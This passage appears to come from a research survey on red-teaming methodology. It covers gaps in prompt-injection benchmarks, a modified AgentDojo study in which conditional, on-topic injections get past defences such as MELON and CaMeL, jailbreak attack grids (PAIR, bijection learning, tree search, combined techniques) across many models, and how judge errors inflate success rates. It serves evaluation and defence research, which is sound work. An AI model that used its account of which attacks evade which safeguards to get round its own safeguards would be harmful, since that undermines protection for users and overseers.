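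The percentages also count attempts, and only about 2 percent of the distinct submissions to LLMail-Inject and a second competition achieved their goal. People may have used obfuscation so often to get past the assistant's filters, and an attacker facing an agent without such filters would have less reason to disguise anything. Damianakis and Psounis acknowledge that the finding rests on one competition and pools different scenarios and levels of defence. The finding is good evidence that the mix of attacks in the benchmarks differs from what attackers try, but it doesn't show which missing class would break the most agents.

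### Combinations of properties

A benchmark can include every property an auditor looks for but never combine two of them in the same attack. In *The Devil is in the Context*, researchers from Microsoft, the University of New South Wales and ETH Zurich looked for such missing combinations. They describe each injection by nine binary properties, including whether the user can see the injected text, whether it takes effect only when a condition is met, whether it is meant to change the agent's memory, and whether it is related to the user's task.

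The classification includes a property only if changing it could affect which defences work, so it covers the user's task and the system around it as well as the injection. For example, a sentence in a document asking the reader to send a report somewhere is an attack if the user wanted a summary, but a legitimate instruction if the user told the agent to do what the document says.

Pairwise coverage is the share of all two-property combinations that occur in at least one attack. An invented test set with three properties and four attacks shows how it works.

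| Attack | Visibility | Timing | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Visible | Immediate | One-off |
| 2 | Hidden | Immediate | One-off |
| 3 | Visible | Conditional | One-off |
| 4 | Visible | Immediate | Lasting |

The three properties form three pairs, each with four combinations of values, for 12 in all. This set covers nine of them, or 75 percent. It has no attack that is both hidden and conditional, both hidden and lasting, or both conditional and lasting. An auditor who checked one property at a time would miss these gaps, because each of the six values appears at least once.

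The tester could reach 100 percent without adding any attacks by keeping attack 1 and replacing the others with one that is visible, conditional and lasting; one that is hidden, immediate and lasting; and one that is hidden, conditional and one-off. Pairwise coverage is appealing because it needs few attacks, but the new set would include only four of the eight possible combinations of all three properties. It would still lack an attack that is hidden, conditional and lasting.

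Nine two-valued properties form 36 pairs and 144 pairwise combinations of values, compared with 512 combinations of all nine. The researchers labelled nine prompt-injection benchmarks and found that 19 of the 144 pairwise combinations, or 13 percent, appeared in none of them. Most of the missing combinations paired two of the less common values, such as hidden or conditional attacks. Of these 36 combinations, 15 were missing, compared with 4 of the other 108.

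The 13 percent figure is for all nine benchmarks together, and a combination counts as covered if it occurs in any of them. The researchers chose varied benchmarks, including two that specialise in attacks on an agent's memory and one that specialises in attacks split across several documents. A developer who runs only one or two general benchmarks will miss many more combinations.

The method could also overstate the gaps. LLMail-Inject contains 208,095 distinct attacks, but the researchers labelled only its four scenarios, so differences in wording among the attacks don't count. Some labels also depend on a convention, such as treating booking a hotel and booking a flight as different topics. A looser definition would move attacks from one value to the other.

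Some gaps are also harder to fill than others. A tester can encode an existing attack in minutes, but a test of lasting effects needs an agent with memory and a second session to check that memory.

### Forty modified AgentDojo cases

The same researchers then asked whether an agent that passed a benchmark would fail on attacks with properties that the benchmark seldom combines. They took all 40 user tasks from AgentDojo's workspace setting and paired each with a randomly chosen attacker's goal. A language model, GPT-5.6 Terra, rewrote every case so that the injection was conditional, related to the user's topic, and aimed at changing the content of the agent's work but not which actions it took. Their automated classifier accepted 35 cases at the first attempt and the other five within three attempts.

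They ran the original and modified cases on GPT-5.6 Luna, a low-cost OpenAI model, with and without four added defences. They also tested Meta SecAlign 70B, an open model trained to resist prompt injection.

| Set-up | How the defence works | Successes on originals | Successes on modified cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luna alone | No added defence | 0 of 40 | 7 of 40 (17.5%) |
| Luna with CaMeL | Separates planning from untrusted data | 0 of 40 | 1 of 40 (2.5%) |
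| Luna with MELON | Compares behaviour with and without the user's task | 0 of 40 | 8 of 40 (20%) |
| Luna with a DeBERTa detector | Uses a small classifier to flag injections | 0 of 40 | 3 of 40 (7.5%) |
| Luna with PromptArmor | Uses a language model to remove injections | 0 of 40 | 3 of 40 (7.5%) |
| Meta SecAlign 70B | Relies on the model's own training | 0 of 40 | 7 of 40 (17.5%) |

A developer who ran only the original cases would have seen perfect scores for all six set-ups, but each set-up failed at least once on the modified cases.

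For Luna alone, the result is unlikely to be chance. If a modified case were no more likely to succeed than its original, all seven differences would go in the same direction only about 1.6 percent of the time. The comparisons between defences are much less certain. MELON did worse than no defence by only one case, and a difference of three successes to none could easily be chance.

The researchers describe a plausible cause of MELON's poor result when they define the properties. MELON looks for an injection by rerunning the agent with the user's task masked, and a conditional injection may stay inactive in that rerun. CaMeL's result was good, but the agent using it completed only 27.5 percent of the users' tasks. These attacks alter the content of the user's task, so they have fewer chances to succeed when the agent seldom finishes it. PromptArmor and the DeBERTa detector each let through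 three attacks, but PromptArmor kept 90 percent of the tasks working and the DeBERTa detector kept 40 percent.

The experiment connects a gap in test coverage to real failures, but it changed several things at once. The rewriting altered the attackers' goals as well as the presentation, and the generator could also edit the user's task, so in this report's terms, the queries changed along with the attacks. It may simply be easier to get an agent to misstate a detail in a summary than to take an action nobody requested, even if the model has no particular weakness to conditional or on-topic attacks.

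The researchers report no control in which the same generator only reworded the original attacks. AgentDojo dates from 2024, and newer models may have learned to recognise its template, so new wording alone might have produced some of the seven successes. The researchers also chose Luna partly because it had a perfect score on the original cases, so the new cases could only match or lower that score.

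They chose the three properties because the AgentDojo workspace could support them without changes to its memory or its rules about trusted sources, and did not draw them from the list of 19 combinations that no benchmark covers. At least one of the other eight benchmarks, AgentPI, already concentrates on attacks that stay on topic and change only content. The experiment therefore shows that a perfect AgentDojo score can hide failures that a differently designed set of cases would find. Whether the 19 uncovered combinations also hide failures is still untested.

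### Tests outside the audits

Audits can include only the tests that their researchers can find and read. Iyer and colleagues acknowledge that private test suites may cover more of their matrix. Including those suites could reduce the number of untested cells but not increase it, so their count of 18 is an upper bound on the gap in the field's testing, although they describe it as a lower bound.

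Other public datasets may already narrow this gap. TaskTracker, one of the twenty datasets in the PIAtlas collection, places harmful requests inside the data that a model reads. These requests appear to belong in the cell for bypassing safety training by indirect injection, which Iyer and colleagues list as untested.

Licences and secrecy further limit the material available. Damianakis and Psounis used only datasets whose licences allowed republication. They note that the security firm Lakera holds a private log of more than 40 million submissions from Gandalf, a game in which people try to trick a model. *The Devil is in the Context* labels AgentPI from the description in the AgentPI paper because the full dataset isn't public.

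An audit of public benchmarks is therefore weak evidence about a developer who also tests in private. It is much stronger evidence about a published defence supported only by a score on AgentDojo or InjecAgent, because the reader knows which attacks the defence faced. Damianakis and Psounis want anyone who reports such a score to also publish the share of attacks in each class. A developer could publish these shares for a private suite without releasing the attacks.

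## Experiments that pair every query with every attack

To learn what the attacks missing from a test set would have broken, a tester has to run them on the same queries as the attacks in the set. As Maple and colleagues point out, researchers who try several versions of an attack usually publish each version's success rate but not the overlap, so readers can't work out the share of queries on which at least one version succeeds. The experiment by Maple and colleagues is the most direct measurement of that share.

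### Many settings of one attack

Maple and colleagues took 100 queries from HarmBench, keeping the proportions of its seven harm categories, and applied two attack methods to them. In the first, PAIR, an attacker model rewrites the query based on the target model's replies. PAIR's three templates instruct the attacker model to use role-play, a logical appeal or an endorsement by an authority. Maple and colleagues ran each template with one, two and three rounds of rewriting, for a total of nine settings.

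The second method, bijection learning, uses worked examples to teach the target an invented letter code and then sends the query in that code. The number of letters changed by the code and the number of examples each took six values, giving 36 settings. The targets were three small open models (Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-0.6B), and HarmBench's classifier judged the replies.

Researchers who publish a new attack tend to report its best setting. Maple and colleagues want them to report two more figures. One is the Variant Sensitivity Measure, or VSM:

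VSM = (best ASR − mean ASR) / best ASR

The mean covers all the settings tested. VSM is 0 when every setting does equally well, and it approaches 1 when only one of many settings works. The other figure is union coverage across the same settings.

On Mistral-7B, PAIR's best setting was the authority template with three rounds, which succeeded on 69 percent of the queries. The nine settings averaged 39.7 percent, so VSM is (69 − 39.7) / 69, or 0.425. Union coverage was 88 percent, so for 19 of the 100 queries, the best setting failed but another succeeded.

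| Attack and target | Settings | Best ASR | Mean ASR | VSM | Union coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR, Mistral-7B | 9 | 69% | 39.7% | 0.425 | 88% |
| PAIR, Qwen3-0.6B | 9 | 75% | 51.6% | 0.312 | 93% |
| Bijection, Mistral-7B | 36 | 81% | 15.9% | 0.803 | 100% |
| Bijection, Qwen3-0.6B | 36 | 52% | 7.1% | 0.864 | 85% |
| Bijection, Llama-3.1-8B | 36 | 17% | 2.7% | 0.842 | 43% |

The last row has the largest relative gap. A developer who replayed only the best setting against Llama-3.1-8B would report a 17 percent success rate, although 43 percent of the queries succeeded with at least one setting. On Mistral-7B, each query succeeded with at least one of the 36 settings.

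Maple and colleagues argue that the best ASR describes an attacker who picks one setting and keeps to it. This is their response to the objection that the best ASR is the right figure to publish because it represents what an attacker can do. They also argue that reporting the extra figures takes little extra work, since anyone who has found a best setting has already run the others.

### How much of the gain comes from variety

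VSM depends heavily on which settings the researcher includes. On Qwen3-0.6B, 24 of the 36 bijection settings never succeeded. Without them, the mean success rate would rise from 7.1 to 21.3 percent and VSM would fall from 0.864 to 0.59, even though the attack and the target would be the same. PAIR's one-round and two-round settings have a similar effect because they are shorter runs. If only the three-round runs count, VSM on Mistral-7B drops from 0.425 to 0.145.

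Union coverage doesn't have this problem, because adding a useless setting doesn't change it. The three-round templates reach 88 percent on Mistral-7B with or without the shorter runs. But the comparison with the best ASR is uneven because each query got one attempt with the best setting and 36 across the full set of bijection settings. Maple and colleagues report no control in which they ran the best setting 36 times.

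For PAIR, luck could explain much of the gain. With one round on Mistral-7B, the three templates broke 19, 17 and 24 percent of the queries. Together they broke 48 percent, close to the 49 percent expected if their successes were statistically independent. This result could come from templates that exploit different weaknesses, or from templates that succeed mostly by chance. Three one-round runs of the authority template alone could have broken up to 56 percent, if each query had the same 24 percent chance every time. Queries differ in difficulty, so the true figure would be lower, but the experiment can't show whether it would fall below 48 percent.

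PAIR's results depend partly on chance. In *SoK: Robustness in Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) used each of 13 attacks to generate ten prompts for each of twelve harmful questions. On nine of the twelve questions, some of PAIR's prompts succeeded and others failed. An experiment that tries each attack only once per query will therefore record some failures where a second try would have succeeded.

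An odder problem with the bijection results is that the best setting on all three models doesn't seem to encode the query. Maple and colleagues define one parameter as the number of letters that the code leaves unchanged, and the best setting has it at 26. By that definition, the target sees the query in plain text after some worked examples. Six such settings, which differ only in the number of examples, broke 95 of the 100 queries on Mistral-7B and 83 of the 85 broken on Qwen3-0.6B. Most of the union on those two models therefore came from sending the plain query several times with different numbers of examples before it.

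The exception is Llama-3.1-8B, where six settings that changed eight letters scored only 4 to 8 percent each but together broke 12 queries that none of the plain-text settings did. A tester who discarded those six for their low scores would have missed more than a quarter of the queries that at least one setting broke. If the judge scored those replies correctly, this is the experiment's best example of weak attacks breaking queries that stronger ones miss.

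The experiment is also weaker evidence about attack families than its figures might suggest. The bijection settings all belong to one family. PAIR's templates are closer to what a taxonomy would call separate families, but Maple and colleagues don't report the union of results for PAIR and bijection learning. They left out closed frontier models because so many runs would have cost too much, and the three small models they used don't represent current models well.

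### The best attack depends on the model

Grids that compare whole attack methods are older. In 2024, Mazeika and colleagues compared 18 methods in HarmBench and concluded that no attack or defence was uniformly effective. *JailbreakRadar* (2024), by Chu and colleagues, sorts 17 attacks into six classes and applies them to 160 questions covering 16 kinds of policy violation. All the models tested were vulnerable, and the defences couldn't stop every class of attack. Chouldechova and colleagues later reused the 160 questions.

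Xu and colleagues ran 13 attacks from seven families on HarmBench queries against ten models from 2023 to 2025. The table shows six of the models, with the most successful attack on each and the best result from any other family.

| Target | Most successful attack | ASR | Best ASR from another family |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v3 | Search guided by word probabilities | 99.0% | 88.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | Search guided by word probabilities | 95.0% | 81.0% |
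| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Disguise as an ordinary task | 79.5% | 42.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Max | Multi-turn conversation | 73.0% | 69.5% |
| o1-mini | Disguise as an ordinary task | 68.5% | 53.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Mutated templates | 64.0% | 54.5% |

Four different attacks each had the highest success rate on at least one of these six models. The search attack succeeded on 99 percent of the queries against DeepSeek-v3 but on none against Qwen2.5-Max, o1-mini or Gemini 2.0 Flash. A developer who chose it for its record on DeepSeek-v3 would have found no weaknesses in those three models.

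The last two columns quantify the argument about the weakest class. If a tester leaves out the most successful family but keeps the other six, the highest ASR falls by 37 points on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and by only 3.5 on Qwen2.5-Max. On Mistral-7B, one of the older models, it doesn't fall at all, because attacks from two families tie for first place. Omitting a family can therefore lower the highest ASR by a lot or not at all, and the tester can't tell which from the remaining results.

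Defences can widen these differences. Xu and colleagues put LlamaGuard, a classifier that screens for harmful content, in front of Llama-3-8B. It stopped all of the search attack's successes and none of PAIR's. A defence that monitors Mistral-7B's internal activity cut the success rates of eleven attacks by at least 96 percent, but it cut the multi-turn attack's rate by only 32 percent and that of an attack using other languages by 20 percent. A library containing only those eleven attacks could have made the defence look almost perfect.

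*Jailbreaking for the Average Jane* (Shukla, Ritik and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that the most effective attack depends on the model and the scenario. Its grid is the largest of these, covering 70 attacks, 15 open models and about 12 million judged responses.

This is good evidence that a single ranking of attacks won't work for every target. It is weaker evidence about union coverage, because an attack that ranks first on one model may still add few queries to those the other attacks already cover.

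### A grid on frontier models

In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) tested three much more recent models, Anthropic's Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. The 7,826 queries fall into ten harm categories with 55 subcategories. Franco used four kinds of attack: PAIR, one-shot persuasion, a tree search in which an attacker model develops several prompts at once and drops the weak ones, and a set of six fixed disguises such as encodings and role-play. An attempt counted as a success only if at least four of five judge models, each from a different company, confirmed it.

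| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search | 8.5% | 5.0% | 8.8% |
| PAIR (about half of the queries) | 7.7% | 4.7% | Not run |
| One-shot persuasion | 3.0% | 0.4% | 7.6% |
| Six fixed disguises | 0.2% | 0.04% | Not run |

Tree search has the highest overall success rate on each model. Franco writes at one point that persuasion was the strongest attack on Fable 5.1, but by the reported counts it was slightly behind tree search. The order often changes within harm categories, so a developer worried about one kind of harm could easily pick the wrong attack from the overall ranking. On cybersecurity queries against Opus 4.8, PAIR succeeded 18.5 percent of the time and tree search 11.4 percent. On physical safety queries against Fable 5, the rates were 6.0 percent for PAIR and 3.4 percent for tree search. On criminal and economic queries against Fable 5.1, persuasion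 succeeded 15.7 percent of the time and tree search 11.3 percent.

The choice of attack also changes how the models compare. Under tree search, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5.1 look almost equal, but under persuasion Fable 5.1 is about two and a half times as vulnerable. Franco used a newer attacker model for Fable 5.1, so some of that difference may come from the attacker. The change of attacker model doesn't affect comparisons between attacks on the same target.

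The range of harms tested also matters. Across tree search and persuasion combined, 8.2 percent of attempts on Fable 5.1 succeeded, but the rate for psychological manipulation was 45.6 percent. Opus 4.8's worst subcategories were technical. Its rate for exploit development was 21.9 percent, while no such attempts succeeded on either Fable model. A test set built around Opus 4.8's known weaknesses would therefore have missed the main weaknesses of Fable 5.1.

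Franco's counts also set limits on union coverage. On Opus 4.8, the upper limit is 1,315 broken queries, or 16.8 percent, if no query was broken more than once. The lower limit is 718 queries, or 9.2 percent, which is the sum of the highest counts from each harm category. It assumes that the most successful attack in each category broke every query that the others did.

| | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
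|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search alone | 8.5% | 5.0% | 8.8% |
| Lowest possible union | 9.2% | 5.5% | 9.4% |
| Highest possible union | 16.8% | 7.9% | 16.4% |

The other attacks add at least about half a percentage point to tree search's success rate. On Opus 4.8 and Fable 5.1, they add at most roughly 8 points, which would nearly double the rate. These gaps are much smaller in percentage points than those on Maple and colleagues' small models, partly because all the attacks succeed less often. The upper limits could rise if Franco completed the missing runs.

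The fixed disguises are by far the weakest attacks. On Opus 4.8, they succeeded in 80 of 46,956 attempts, so they can add at most about one point to the union, even if their successes never overlap with those of other attacks.

### Combined techniques

Attackers often combine several techniques in one prompt. For *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), Timm, Struppek and colleagues at the safety organisation FAR.AI collected 67 techniques that can form more than 100 million combinations. They drew 1,000 combinations at random and had an experienced red-teamer choose another 500. They tested these combinations on 360 queries about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear, explosive and cyber threats. None of the attacks adapted to the target's replies.

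A combination counted as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on more than 75 percent of the queries in at least one of the five domains.

| Target | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 chosen by an expert |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

Some techniques raised success rates in every domain on both vulnerable models, while others had mixed effects. Weaknesses also differed between versions of a model. The expert's combinations included ten universal jailbreaks for biological queries on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5, but Grok 4.5 was no better in the other four domains.

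One result suggests that careful selection doesn't uncover new kinds of weakness. Timm and colleagues calculated each pool's average success rate for each of the ten pairings of a vulnerable model with a domain. The pairings ranked in almost the same order for the random and expert pools (correlation 0.93). They conclude that the expert attacked the same weak points more effectively and didn't find different ones.

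However, both pools drew on the same 67 techniques and spread their combinations evenly over 23 basic strategies. The result therefore compares two ways of sampling a broad collection, and a narrow library might not have ranked the domains so well. Averages for ten pairings also can't show whether the two pools succeeded on the same queries. The correlation does suggest that a tester who only wants to know which domains are weakest can sample a broad taxonomy at random, without an expert.

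This procedure also doesn't test every combination on every query. To save money, Timm and colleagues tried each combination on a small sample of queries and kept it only if it succeeded on enough of them. This is a sensible way to look for universal jailbreaks, but it removes attacks that work on only a few queries, even when no other attack works on those queries, like attack C in the earlier ten-query example.

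The high threshold also explains why Claude Fable 5 had no universal jailbreaks in this test but 620 confirmed successful attacks in Franco's. Timm and colleagues don't count an attack that breaks only 5 percent of queries. Franco also used adaptive attacks and included milder harms such as misinformation, on which Fable 5 did worst.

### Predicting a model's average from a few prompts

Helm, Liu and Yang (2026), in *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*, show that, for one purpose, a handful of prompts is enough to assess how vulnerable a model is without a full grid. They sent 2,622 prompts to 79 models, from small open ones to large commercial ones. Each prompt was the final message of a longer attack conversation, sent on its own. They recorded the share of prompts that succeeded on each model.

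They then repeatedly treated 50 of the models as known and tried to predict the results of the other 29 from a few randomly chosen prompts. Their method combines the success rate on those prompts with an estimate from known models that give similar replies, on the assumption that models which answer alike will be about equally vulnerable.

Helm and colleagues tried to identify the most susceptible quarter of models. They scored the predictions by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is higher when a method finds more of the susceptible models and flags fewer others by mistake. A perfect method scores 1, and random guessing scores about 0.25. Their method scored 0.84 with ten prompts and 0.94 with fifty.

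Comparing a model with its neighbours helps mainly when there are very few prompts. Compared with using the random sample alone, it reduced the average error in the predicted success rate by about 5 percentage points with five prompts, but by only 0.3 points with fifty.

Sampling theory predicts this. If a model complies with 30 percent of prompts, the success rate on 50 random ones has a standard error of about 6.5 points, whether the full set contains 2,622 prompts or a million. Models can differ by far more than that. Helm and colleagues gave one small model 100 different system prompts (the standing instructions a developer puts before a conversation), and the success rate ranged from 22 to 80 percent.

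The study also gives some evidence that safety tests don't need many harm categories. Replies to prompts from any one category helped predict success rates in the others, and even replies to harmless prompts predicted them about as well as replies to a typical harmful category. Helm and colleagues suggest that their method picks up a model's general behaviour more than its specific weaknesses. That may hold across 79 very different models, some of which comply with nearly everything and others with almost nothing. But Franco's three models come from one company and have much closer averages, and their weaknesses in particular categories differ sharply.

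But even a perfect prediction of a model's average ASR would not reveal its worst case or which attacks it is vulnerable to. In Xu and colleagues' grid, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash have nearly the same average ASR over the 13 attacks, 23.2 and 23.6 percent. The most successful attack worked on 79.5 percent of queries for Claude and 64 percent for Gemini, and the two models were vulnerable to different attacks.

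Helm and colleagues' data can't be used to calculate union coverage, because each prompt presents its query in only one way. A sample that gives the right average can still miss the union. Suppose 20 attacks are each tried on the same 100 queries. Nineteen of the attacks break the same 10 queries, and the twentieth breaks 30 others. The average ASR is 11 percent, while union coverage is 40 percent.

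A tester with a limited budget picks ten of the attacks at random and runs them on all 100 queries. The sample includes the unusual attack half the time.

| Attacks tested | Runs | Average ASR | Union coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 20 | 2,000 | 11% | 40% |
| Ten, including the unusual one | 1,000 | 12% | 40% |
| Ten, without the unusual one | 1,000 | 10% | 10% |

The average is always within a point of the true value because one attack in twenty barely changes it, but the union is either exactly right or 30 points too low. A tester who gets a union of 10 percent can't tell from that result that anything is missing.

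The tester could save more money by using fewer queries. Union coverage is the share of queries on which at least one of the 20 attacks works, so a random sample of queries can estimate it. Running all 20 attacks on 25 randomly chosen queries would take only 500 runs and estimate union coverage with a standard error of less than 10 points.

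## How scoring errors can exaggerate what a broad test finds

The main objection to union coverage figures is that scoring errors can inflate them. A query counts as covered once the judge records one success on it, so every extra attack gives the judge another chance to mark a failure as a success. A broad test can therefore seem to find new weaknesses even when the target has resisted every attack.

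### How false successes add up

Suppose that a judge wrongly passes a share *f* of failed replies (its false-positive rate) and that its errors are independent. If a query resists all *K* attacks, the formula for repeated tries gives the chance that the judge marks it as broken anyway:

1 − (1 − *f*)ᴷ

Nguyen and colleagues give the example of a judge that wrongly marks 1 percent of replies as successful attacks. With 50 tries per query, it would count 39.5 percent of queries as broken even if no attack had succeeded. Other values give the following results.

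| False-positive rate | 1 attack | 9 attacks | 36 attacks | 50 attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 0.2% | 1.8% | 7.0% | 9.5% |
| 1% | 1.0% | 8.6% | 30.4% | 39.5% |
| 2% | 2.0% | 16.6% | 51.7% | 63.6% |

These errors have much less effect on the score of a single attack. If a target resists all 36 attacks on each of 100 queries, and the judge wrongly marks 1 percent of responses as successful attacks, the best single attack will most likely score 3 or 4 percent, while union coverage will be about 30 percent. Judge errors produce that entire gap of roughly 26 points, which is as large as many of the gaps that Maple and colleagues found between the best setting of an attack and the union of its settings.

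At the same average error rate, errors that cluster on the same queries inflate the union less than independent errors do. A judge that always misreads the same one query in a hundred, and no others, adds only one point to the union however many attacks the tester runs. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared automated judges with 6,642 human labels and found that the judges' accuracy varies considerably between queries, so real errors probably cluster to some extent.

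The same arithmetic applies to repeated attempts with one attack. Giving a narrow test as many attempts as a broad one therefore makes the comparison fairer, but only if the judge's error rate is the same on both sets of replies.

### What stricter scoring does to success rates

The concern dates back at least to *StrongREJECT* (2024), in which Souly and colleagues argued that unreliable judges can inflate published success rates. Their scoring method scores a refusal as zero and rates any other reply on how specific and convincing it is.

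Nguyen and colleagues compared a judge following these instructions with keyword matching, which counts any reply without a stock refusal phrase as a success. They used eight attacks, three small models and 50 requests. The average success rate was 68.3 percent under keyword matching and 26.8 percent under the stricter judge.

Attacks that translate the request into a language with little training data ranked first under keyword matching, with 144 successes out of 150, but last under the stricter judge, with 4. In 31 of the 50 Vicuna replies that the researchers reviewed, the model had only translated the request back into English.

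Nguyen and colleagues don't report the union, meaning the share of requests that at least one attack broke, but their success rates set limits on it. On Llama 2, the union of the eight attacks was at least 92 percent according to keyword matching and at most 80 percent according to the stricter judge. On Vicuna, it was 100 percent under both, because the stricter judge counted a persuasion attack as successful on all 50 requests. Changing the judge can therefore shrink the union considerably or leave it unchanged.

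However, Nguyen and colleagues didn't validate the stricter judge against independent labels, and the model that served as the judge also wrote the prompts for the persuasion attack. For plain requests repeated a hundred times on Llama 2, the stricter judge gave a figure of 50 percent, compared with 100 percent under keyword matching and about 42 percent in an informal manual check.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Real is Your Jailbreak?*, used human judgment as the standard. They ran five attacks on four older models with 200 queries from AdvBench, and five graduate students settled disagreements by majority vote. The table averages the success rates over the four models.

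| Attack | Human vote | StrongREJECT | HarmBench classifier | Keyword matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting and nesting | 17.5% | 30.0% | 59.4% | 83.9% |
| PAIR | 12.0% | 25.4% | 32.9% | 60.0% |
| Tree search | 11.6% | 25.0% | 28.9% | 63.0% |
| Nested fiction | 8.8% | 18.3% | 28.5% | 52.4% |
| Encrypted coding task | 5.8% | 6.8% | 29.8% | 90.9% |
| Average | 11.1% | 21.1% | 35.9% | 70.0% |

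Keyword matching ranks the encrypted coding task first among the attacks, although the human vote ranks it last. StrongREJECT's average is nearly twice that of the human vote, but it ranks the attacks in the same order. The HarmBench classifier, which Maple and colleagues also used, overstates the score for tree search by 17 points and for rewriting by 42, so subtracting the same amount from every attack's score would leave large errors.

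The PAIR row may be unreliable. Six of the seven automated judges that Liu and colleagues tested have exactly the same PAIR scores on Vicuna and GPT-4o mini, which looks like a copying error.

A stricter definition of success also explains part of the fall in these rates. Liu and colleagues count vague or factually wrong answers as failed attacks, whereas the human labellers for *A Coin Flip for Safety* could count wrong answers as harmful if the model was trying to comply. The stricter rule makes sense for technical instructions, which are of little use if they don't work, but less so for harassment, where the text itself may be the harm, as Nguyen and colleagues point out.

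In *JailMeter*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) re-evaluated 11 attack methods on 12 Llama and GPT models. Their judge extracts the parts of a reply relevant to the original question and counts the attack as successful only if those parts answer the question completely. They report substantially lower success rates than originally published for some methods that restate, split up or repeatedly revise the query. These methods can drift from the original request, so the target model answers a different question without refusing. But the original experiments also differed in other ways, such as the models tested, so stricter scoring may explain only part of the drop.

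### How often judges err

Huang and colleagues also tested the judges. They sent GPT-4o mini 660 attack prompts, discarded replies containing stock refusals, and labelled 330 of the rest by hand. Their published scores imply 73 real successes and 257 failures.

The HarmBench classifier wrongly counted 54 of the failed attacks (21 percent) as successes, and the judge from *JailbreakRadar* wrongly counted 233 (91 percent). Huang and colleagues' own judge made this error on 5, just under 2 percent. Even at that rate, if errors were independent across attacks, testing each query with 36 attacks would lead the judge to mark about half of all resistant queries as broken.

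These rates apply only to replies without an obvious refusal, which are the hardest to score. If one failed reply in 20 lacked an obvious refusal and the HarmBench classifier made no mistakes on the others, its overall false-positive rate would be about 1 percent. The 1 percent in the worked example is therefore realistic.

The labels behind *A Coin Flip for Safety* also come from difficult cases. The researchers ran five attacks on four open models and had people check only the replies that an automated judge had flagged as harmful. By the paper's counts, people agreed with the judge on 1,437 of the 6,642 replies, or 22 percent. (The paper reverses the percentages, but it also describes harmless ratings as the most common, which fits the counts.) Its main finding, that judges do little better than a coin flip, comes from these flagged replies, so it doesn't describe their accuracy on ordinary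 refusals.

Attacks that make many attempts gain most from such errors. In one comparison in the paper, Best-of-N, which repeatedly makes random changes to a prompt, had the highest reported success rate but the lowest after the researchers multiplied each attack's rate by the share of flagged replies that were really harmful.

That correction can be too harsh, because a query counts as broken if even one of its flagged replies is real. If each flagged reply has a 22 percent chance of being real, a query with one flagged reply has a 22 percent chance of being broken, and a query with five has a 71 percent chance if the errors are independent. The researchers therefore advise testers to collect several flagged replies per query instead of stopping at the first.

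Using several judges doesn't correct mistakes they share. Franco's grid on frontier models counted a success only when at least four of five judge models agreed, which should remove most random errors. But *A Coin Flip for Safety* found queries on which its judges agreed almost unanimously and were consistently wrong.

### What the settings with no successes show

Maple and colleagues report no manual check of their successes, but their table provides some evidence against the objection. On Mistral-7B, 15 of the 36 settings of bijection learning, the letter-code attack, had no successes on any of the 100 queries, so the judge scored 1,500 replies without a false success.

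If the false-positive rate were 1 percent, the chance of finding no false positives in this sample would be about 3 in 10 million. When a test finds no errors in *n* cases, the 95 percent upper limit on the error rate is roughly 3/*n*, which here is 0.2 percent. At that rate, false positives would mark at most about 7 percent of resistant queries as broken over 36 settings, far too few to explain why every query was scored as broken in at least one setting. The other two models each had 24 settings with no errors, and pooling all 63 such settings across the three models lowers the limit to about 0.05 percent.

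Picking out settings because they scored zero could bias this estimate. With a 1 percent error rate, more than a third of completely useless settings would score zero by luck. But luck is unlikely to explain the 15 settings on Mistral-7B, because they are exactly the settings in which the code left at most ten letters unchanged and the prompt included more than one worked example.

A bigger problem is that these replies may have been obvious failures. A small model that can't follow the code probably produces nonsense or irrelevant text, which judges rarely mistake for a harmful answer. On Huang and colleagues' harder set, the same classifier wrongly counted 21 percent of the failures as successes. The limit of 0.2 percent therefore may not hold in settings where the target understood the query, and those settings account for most of the union.

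For Llama-3.1-8B, the six settings that changed eight letters recorded 35 successes in 600 replies. These successes covered 16 queries, including 12 that no plain-text setting broke. A 2 percent false-positive rate would produce about 12 false successes in 600 replies, so it remains uncertain how many of the 35 are real.

If all 35 successes were independent errors, though, they would have fallen on about 30 queries instead of 16. The clustering suggests that either the target has real weaknesses on those queries or the judge misreads them the same way each time. Reading the 35 replies would show which explanation is right.

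### Successes that the judge misses

Judges also make the opposite mistake, which makes a target look safer than it is. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, the average success rate was 2 percent when scored by OpenAI's moderation tool, a general filter for harmful content, and 11 percent when scored by human vote. In Huang and colleagues' test, a judge following the StrongREJECT instructions wrongly counted about 3 percent of failures as successes but caught only 26 percent of the real successes. When the much newer GPT-5.1 was the judge model, it caught none using the same instructions.

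*A Coin Flip for Safety* can't show how often judges miss harmful replies, because people labelled only the replies that were flagged. Most published evidence about judges in this area concerns inflated rates, but that may be partly because researchers have mostly looked for inflation.

A broad test can recover some missed successes. If a judge has an independent 26 percent chance of catching each real success, it has a 78 percent chance of catching at least one when five attacks break a query, but only a 26 percent chance when one attack does. A new attack family adds queries that only a single attack breaks to the union of broken queries, so missed successes can hide the benefit of breadth. False successes can also make breadth appear useful when it isn't.

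Extra attempts don't help when a judge can't recognize successes from a whole family of attacks. In Nguyen and colleagues' study, one trained classifier counted no successes for a fictional-scenario attack in 150 cases, while the judge using StrongREJECT's instructions counted 56. Without reliable labels, nobody can tell which judge was more accurate, but a developer who used only the classifier might have dropped the attack as ineffective.

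### How to check the results of a broad test

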